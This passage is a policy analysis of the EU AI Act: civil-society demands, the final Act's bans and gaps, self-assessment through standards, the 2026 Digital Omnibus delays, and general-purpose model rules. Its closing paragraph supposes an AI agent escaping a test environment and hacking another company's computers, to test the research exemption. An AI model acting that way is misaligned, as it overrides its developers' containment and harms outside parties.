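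The Commission's official explanation is limited evidence, because the Commission had little reason to credit people who accused it of hiding behind ethics. It also had to stress the single market, since the EU's power to harmonise that market was the main legal basis for the proposal. Parliament was open to the campaign, as the 116 MEPs showed, so critics could have influenced the Commission through the institutions it credited. Evidence that they did would have to come from 2019 and early 2020, when the Commission was moving towards a law, so the letters of 2021 are too late to show it.

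Burri offers a rival account, in which the ethical principles led to the law instead of delaying it. Engineers' associations, companies and civil-society groups had been writing such principles for years, and in Burri's view states then absorbed them into binding law, a process Burri calls "norm diffusion". The proposal's rules on data correspond to earlier principles against bias, its rules on information to principles of transparency, and its rules on robustness to principles of safety.

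The Commission's own account supports part of this. It wrote that its main requirements for high-risk systems "derived from" the expert group's guidelines. It left out societal and environmental well-being as too vague for a law, and privacy because other legislation already covered it. But Burri concedes that diffusion has no clear causes, and that ethical principles do not explain the proposal's procedural duties, such as risk management. The Commission had also planned essentially the same requirements for the voluntary label, so the guidelines can explain much of the law's content but not why the Commission chose a law over a label. The critics' argument and the Commission's reasoning coincide on that choice, whether or not one influenced the other.

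Burri also thinks the proposal took on the softness of ethics along with its content. Providers would be legally bound to reduce risks until they were "judged acceptable", but the providers themselves would make that judgement, at least until a court disagreed. Burri calls these obligations "soft duties".

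## How far does the AI Act answer the critics?

The AI Act answers the critics' oldest complaint, that companies could ignore the rules without punishment. It bans some uses of AI and sets large fines for breaking the bans. But several bans have exceptions for the police and border authorities, and the Act often lets the company that sells a high-risk system judge whether the system complies.

### Demands and results

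On 30 November 2021, seven months after the Commission's proposal, EDRi and 119 other organisations set out the changes they wanted Parliament and the Council to make. EDRi's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021) summarises their statement, which Access Now helped to draft. The organisations called for more bans than the January letter had, and also for duties on deployers (the organisations that use AI systems) and rights that affected people could invoke themselves.

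*The European Union's AI Act*, by Smuha and Yeung, describes how the Council and Parliament sought different changes to the proposal. Yeung had been a member of the expert group that Smuha coordinated. In December 2022 the Council narrowed the definition of AI and exempted national security. In June 2023 Parliament voted for an unconditional ban on live biometric identification in public places, several other bans, remedies for affected people and a mandatory fundamental rights impact assessment. The two institutions adopted a compromise in spring 2024.

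The coalition judged the Act in Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (3 April 2024), a joint analysis to which EDRi and Access Now contributed. The last two demands below come from that analysis, not from the 2021 summary.

| Demand | What the 2024 Act provides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on social scoring | Ban where scoring leads to unjustified, disproportionate or out-of-context disadvantage (Article 5) | Partly met |
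| Ban on remote biometric identification in public places, for everyone | Ban on live use by police, with three exceptions; other uses high-risk (Article 5) | Partly met |
| Ban on emotion recognition | Ban at work and in education; other uses high-risk (Article 5) | Partly met |
| Ban on discriminatory biometric categorisation | Ban on inferring traits such as race, beliefs or sexual orientation, with an exception for some police work (Article 5) | Partly met |
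| Ban on predicting crime | Ban on predicting a person's offences from profiling or personality alone (Article 5) | Partly met |
| Ban on profiling and risk assessment in migration | High-risk requirements | Refused |
| Published impact assessment by all deployers of high-risk systems | Duty for public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers (Article 27) | Partly met |
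| Public register of high-risk uses | Duty for public authorities; police and migration entries secret (Article 49) | Partly met |
| Right to an explanation | Right for people significantly affected by a decision based on most listed high-risk systems (Article 86) | Partly met |
| Right to a judicial remedy | Right to complain to an authority (Article 85) | Partly met |
| Strong, well-funded enforcement | Large fines (Article 99), but member states fund most of the authorities | Partly met |
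| No blanket exemption for national security | Full exemption (Article 2) | Refused |
| Same rules for exported systems | No such rule | Refused |

The coalition won none of these demands in full. But it had asked for total bans, so a demand counts as partly met if the Act's ban has a single exception. The critics gained a good deal compared with the 2021 proposal. The Act prohibited eight practices instead of four, and it included the impact assessment that the Commission had turned down.

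The gaps are widest where the state uses AI. Police may identify people live in public places to search for particular victims, to prevent a specific and imminent threat such as a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. They need authorisation from a court or an independent authority. Smuha and Yeung fear that governments will install cameras for these rare cases and then find other uses for them. The Act sets weaker conditions for police searches of recorded footage. Amnesty International and its partners object to this because they consider such searches just as invasive as live identification.

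The coalition found that none of the bans had any real effect in migration. The list of high-risk systems omits tools that forecast migration in order to stop it, and AI in the EU's large migration databases does not have to comply until 2030.

The national security exemption covers private companies as well as public agencies. The coalition says a government could invoke it to introduce biometric mass surveillance without any of the Act's safeguards. It also says EU case law requires a justification in each case. Defenders of the exemption can cite the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states. That is a good reason for the EU not to supervise intelligence services, but a weaker reason to exempt the companies that sell to them.

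The impact assessment requires a deployer to list the risks to people and the measures it will take if those risks occur. It does not expressly require the deployer to decide whether the risks are acceptable or to prevent them. Late in the talks, negotiators dropped a duty to consult outsiders. Public authorities must put a summary of the assessment in the EU database, but private companies need not register their use, so a rejected job applicant cannot look up whether the employer used a high-risk system.

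The coalition wrote that public interest organisations could not complain to the authorities, but Article 85 gives this right to any "natural or legal person", which includes an association. The coalition also objected, correctly, that the Act gives affected people no right to have such an organisation represent them.

Fines for a prohibited practice can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other violations the limit is €15 million or 3 percent. Each member state decides whether and how much its public authorities can be fined, so a police force may face no fine.

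### One technology under three sets of rules

An employer might want software that infers boredom or anger from workers' faces, and a police force might want similar software for interviewing suspects.

Under the 2019 Ethics Guidelines, both the employer and the police could use it. The guidelines listed lie detection and the reading of personality from tiny facial expressions as concerns, and called for proportionate use. The employer could work through the assessment list, notice a problem with privacy or human oversight, and go ahead anyway, as long as it obeyed existing law such as data protection rules. The expert group later recommended making the guidelines mandatory for the public sector, which would have bound the police, but this recommendation had no legal force either.

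Under the 2021 proposal, the employer and the police could both still use the software. It would be high-risk when the police used it, and when the employer used it to select or monitor staff. The provider would have to meet the mandatory requirements and carry out its own conformity assessment. The employer and the police would both have to tell people that the system was in operation.

The 2024 Act treats the two cases differently. The employer's use has been illegal since 2 February 2025, unless it serves medical or safety reasons. The ban applies only to emotions inferred from biometric data such as a face or voice, so it does not cover software that infers a worker's mood from typed messages. The police can still use the system, which the Act classes as high-risk. Its provider will need an outside conformity assessment unless it follows official standards, a stricter rule than in the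 2021 proposal. But unlike the proposal, the Act does not require the police to tell the suspect if the law permits the system for investigating crime, and their entry in the database is secret.

The Act bases the workplace ban on the doubtful science behind emotion recognition and the imbalance of power between employer and worker. Both reasons apply at least as strongly to a police interview. The coalition saw the distinction between workplaces and policing as a sign that the EU was willing to test the most intrusive systems on the most marginalised people.

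### Self-regulation inside the law

The 2021 proposal treated every system in a listed use as high-risk. Article 6(3) of the Act lets a provider decide that its own system is an exception because it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Such a system might only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a human decision. Software that puts CVs into a standard format could qualify unless it also profiles the applicants, because the Act always treats profiling in a listed use as high-risk.

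The coalition blamed this filter on heavy lobbying by industry and said it had turned the risk classification into "a self-regulatory exercise". The Council had proposed the filter in 2022, and Parliament kept it. *Packed with loopholes* (2024), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, also counts letting companies assess their own risks among the Act's five main flaws. But the provider must document its reasoning and register the system, and the authorities can overrule its assessment, none of which applied to companies that used the 2019 checklist.

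As in the 2021 proposal, most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems carry out their own conformity assessment and are the first to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If a provider follows harmonised standards, which are technical rules that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, its system is presumed to comply unless someone proves otherwise. The standards are formally voluntary, but Smuha and Yeung expect them to determine in practice how much protection people get.

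They call this arrangement "meta-regulation" because the law requires companies to set up internal controls, which the authorities mostly check afterwards, when they have grounds for suspicion. They warn that companies could influence the standards, since large firms tend to dominate the committees. They also object that the engineers who write standards rarely know human rights law, and that no general measurement can settle whether a system violates a right, because that depends on the particular case. In the trial of the expert group's assessment list, most respondents did not understand why they should consider fundamental rights at all. For similar reasons, the 2021 coalition had wanted to restrict standards to purely technical questions.

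As evidence, Smuha and Yeung cite Larson and Jordan's study of toy safety. Over two years, toy recalls were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU, where makers can certify their own products, than in the United States, where an independent body must verify them. The comparison is suggestive, but recalls also depend on how hard the authorities look for unsafe toys. Smuha and Yeung's other example, the French company PIP, shows that outside checks can fail too. PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone although a reputable German certifier, which did not have to inspect the implants themselves, had approved its quality management.

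The Act also keeps the expert group's ethical principles as soft law. Recital 27, part of the Act's introductory text, restates the group's seven requirements from 2019 as non-binding principles and encourages companies and standards bodies to take them into account. Article 95 supports voluntary codes of conduct for systems that are not high-risk. These provisions supplement the binding rules, so they do little harm if those rules work. They would resemble the old voluntary approach only if providers used the filter to move many systems out of the high-risk category.

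Smuha and Yeung welcomed the EU's acceptance that AI needs binding obligations, but doubted that the Act would offer much more than a "veneer of legal protection". They based this prediction on the Act's design, and expected no evidence of its effectiveness before the end of 2026. The EU has since postponed the rules that would provide most of that evidence.

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay and simplify parts of the Act (Euronews, 2025). Parliament backed the changes in its final vote in June 2026 by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most high-risk duties were due to begin.

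The text signed by Parliament and the Council of the EU (2026) postpones the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, by sixteen months to 2 December 2027. It postpones the duties for AI in regulated products by a year to 2 August 2028. The delay also applies to deployers' duties, including fundamental rights impact assessments.

Systems on sale before the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* predicts that companies will rush non-compliant systems to market before the deadline. The exemption gives them a reason to do so, because a company that has lawfully sold one unit can keep selling the same model.

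The official reason for the delay, given in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is that the technical standards were late and many member states had not set up their authorities in time. The critics had warned against leaving so much to standards bodies, though they had feared weak standards rather than late ones.

Other changes affect how much outsiders can see and do:

- **Registration.** A provider that uses the Article 6(3) filter must still register its system and name the condition it relies on. It no longer has to enter a summary of its reasons. Authorities can request the full assessment, but journalists and campaigners lose the easiest way to spot a doubtful one.
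- **AI literacy.** Companies previously had to take measures to ensure that staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. They now have to take measures that support its development, without guaranteeing any particular level.
- **Supervision.** The AI Office, the Commission's own AI regulator, gained sole responsibility for many systems built on the same company's general-purpose model, and for AI in very large online platforms and search engines.

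The Omnibus also added a ban on "nudifier" apps, which make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers general image generators if users can foreseeably produce such material and the provider has no adequate safeguards. The European Commission's *AI Act* web page now lists nine prohibited practices.

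EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), to which Access Now contributed, concludes that the law "should never have been put forward" and that it emboldens industry lobbying. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* argues that the Commission should have provided guidance, resources and timely standards instead of reopening the Act. *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026), by the consumer organisation BEUC, is less severe. It criticises the delay but notes that stricter rules for credit scoring and for life and health insurance remain.

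In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo makes the opposite complaint, that the Act overregulates and places excessive demands on high-risk systems. The Omnibus, in Raposo's view, merely gives everyone "more time to remain uncertain". Raposo also objects that a single standard has to suit fields as different as health care and policing, that too few certifiers can assess a product under several EU laws at once, and that companies get little in return for testing products in a regulatory sandbox. Raposo nevertheless praises the nudifier ban as a specific answer to a demonstrable problem.

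Raposo does not estimate how much innovation Europe has lost, so the claim that the Act damages Europe's AI industry remains an assertion. The point about complexity is better supported. Vague and overlapping rules favour companies that can afford many lawyers, which should also worry the Act's critics on the other side. Raposo agrees with Smuha and Yeung that the standards are a weak point, but wants rules that are easier to follow, while Smuha and Yeung want more independent scrutiny.

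### General-purpose models

The Act also regulates general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and hardly featured in the 2019 debate. Their providers must keep technical documentation, comply with copyright law and summarise their training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents, though they can do the testing themselves. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

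The Act's research exemption may limit these powers. Smuha and Yeung note that the Act does not cover systems used solely for research and innovation. Suppose an AI agent broke out of a test environment and hacked another company's computers. Its developer could argue that the agent was still a research system, and the Commission could reply that attacking another company is no longer only research.
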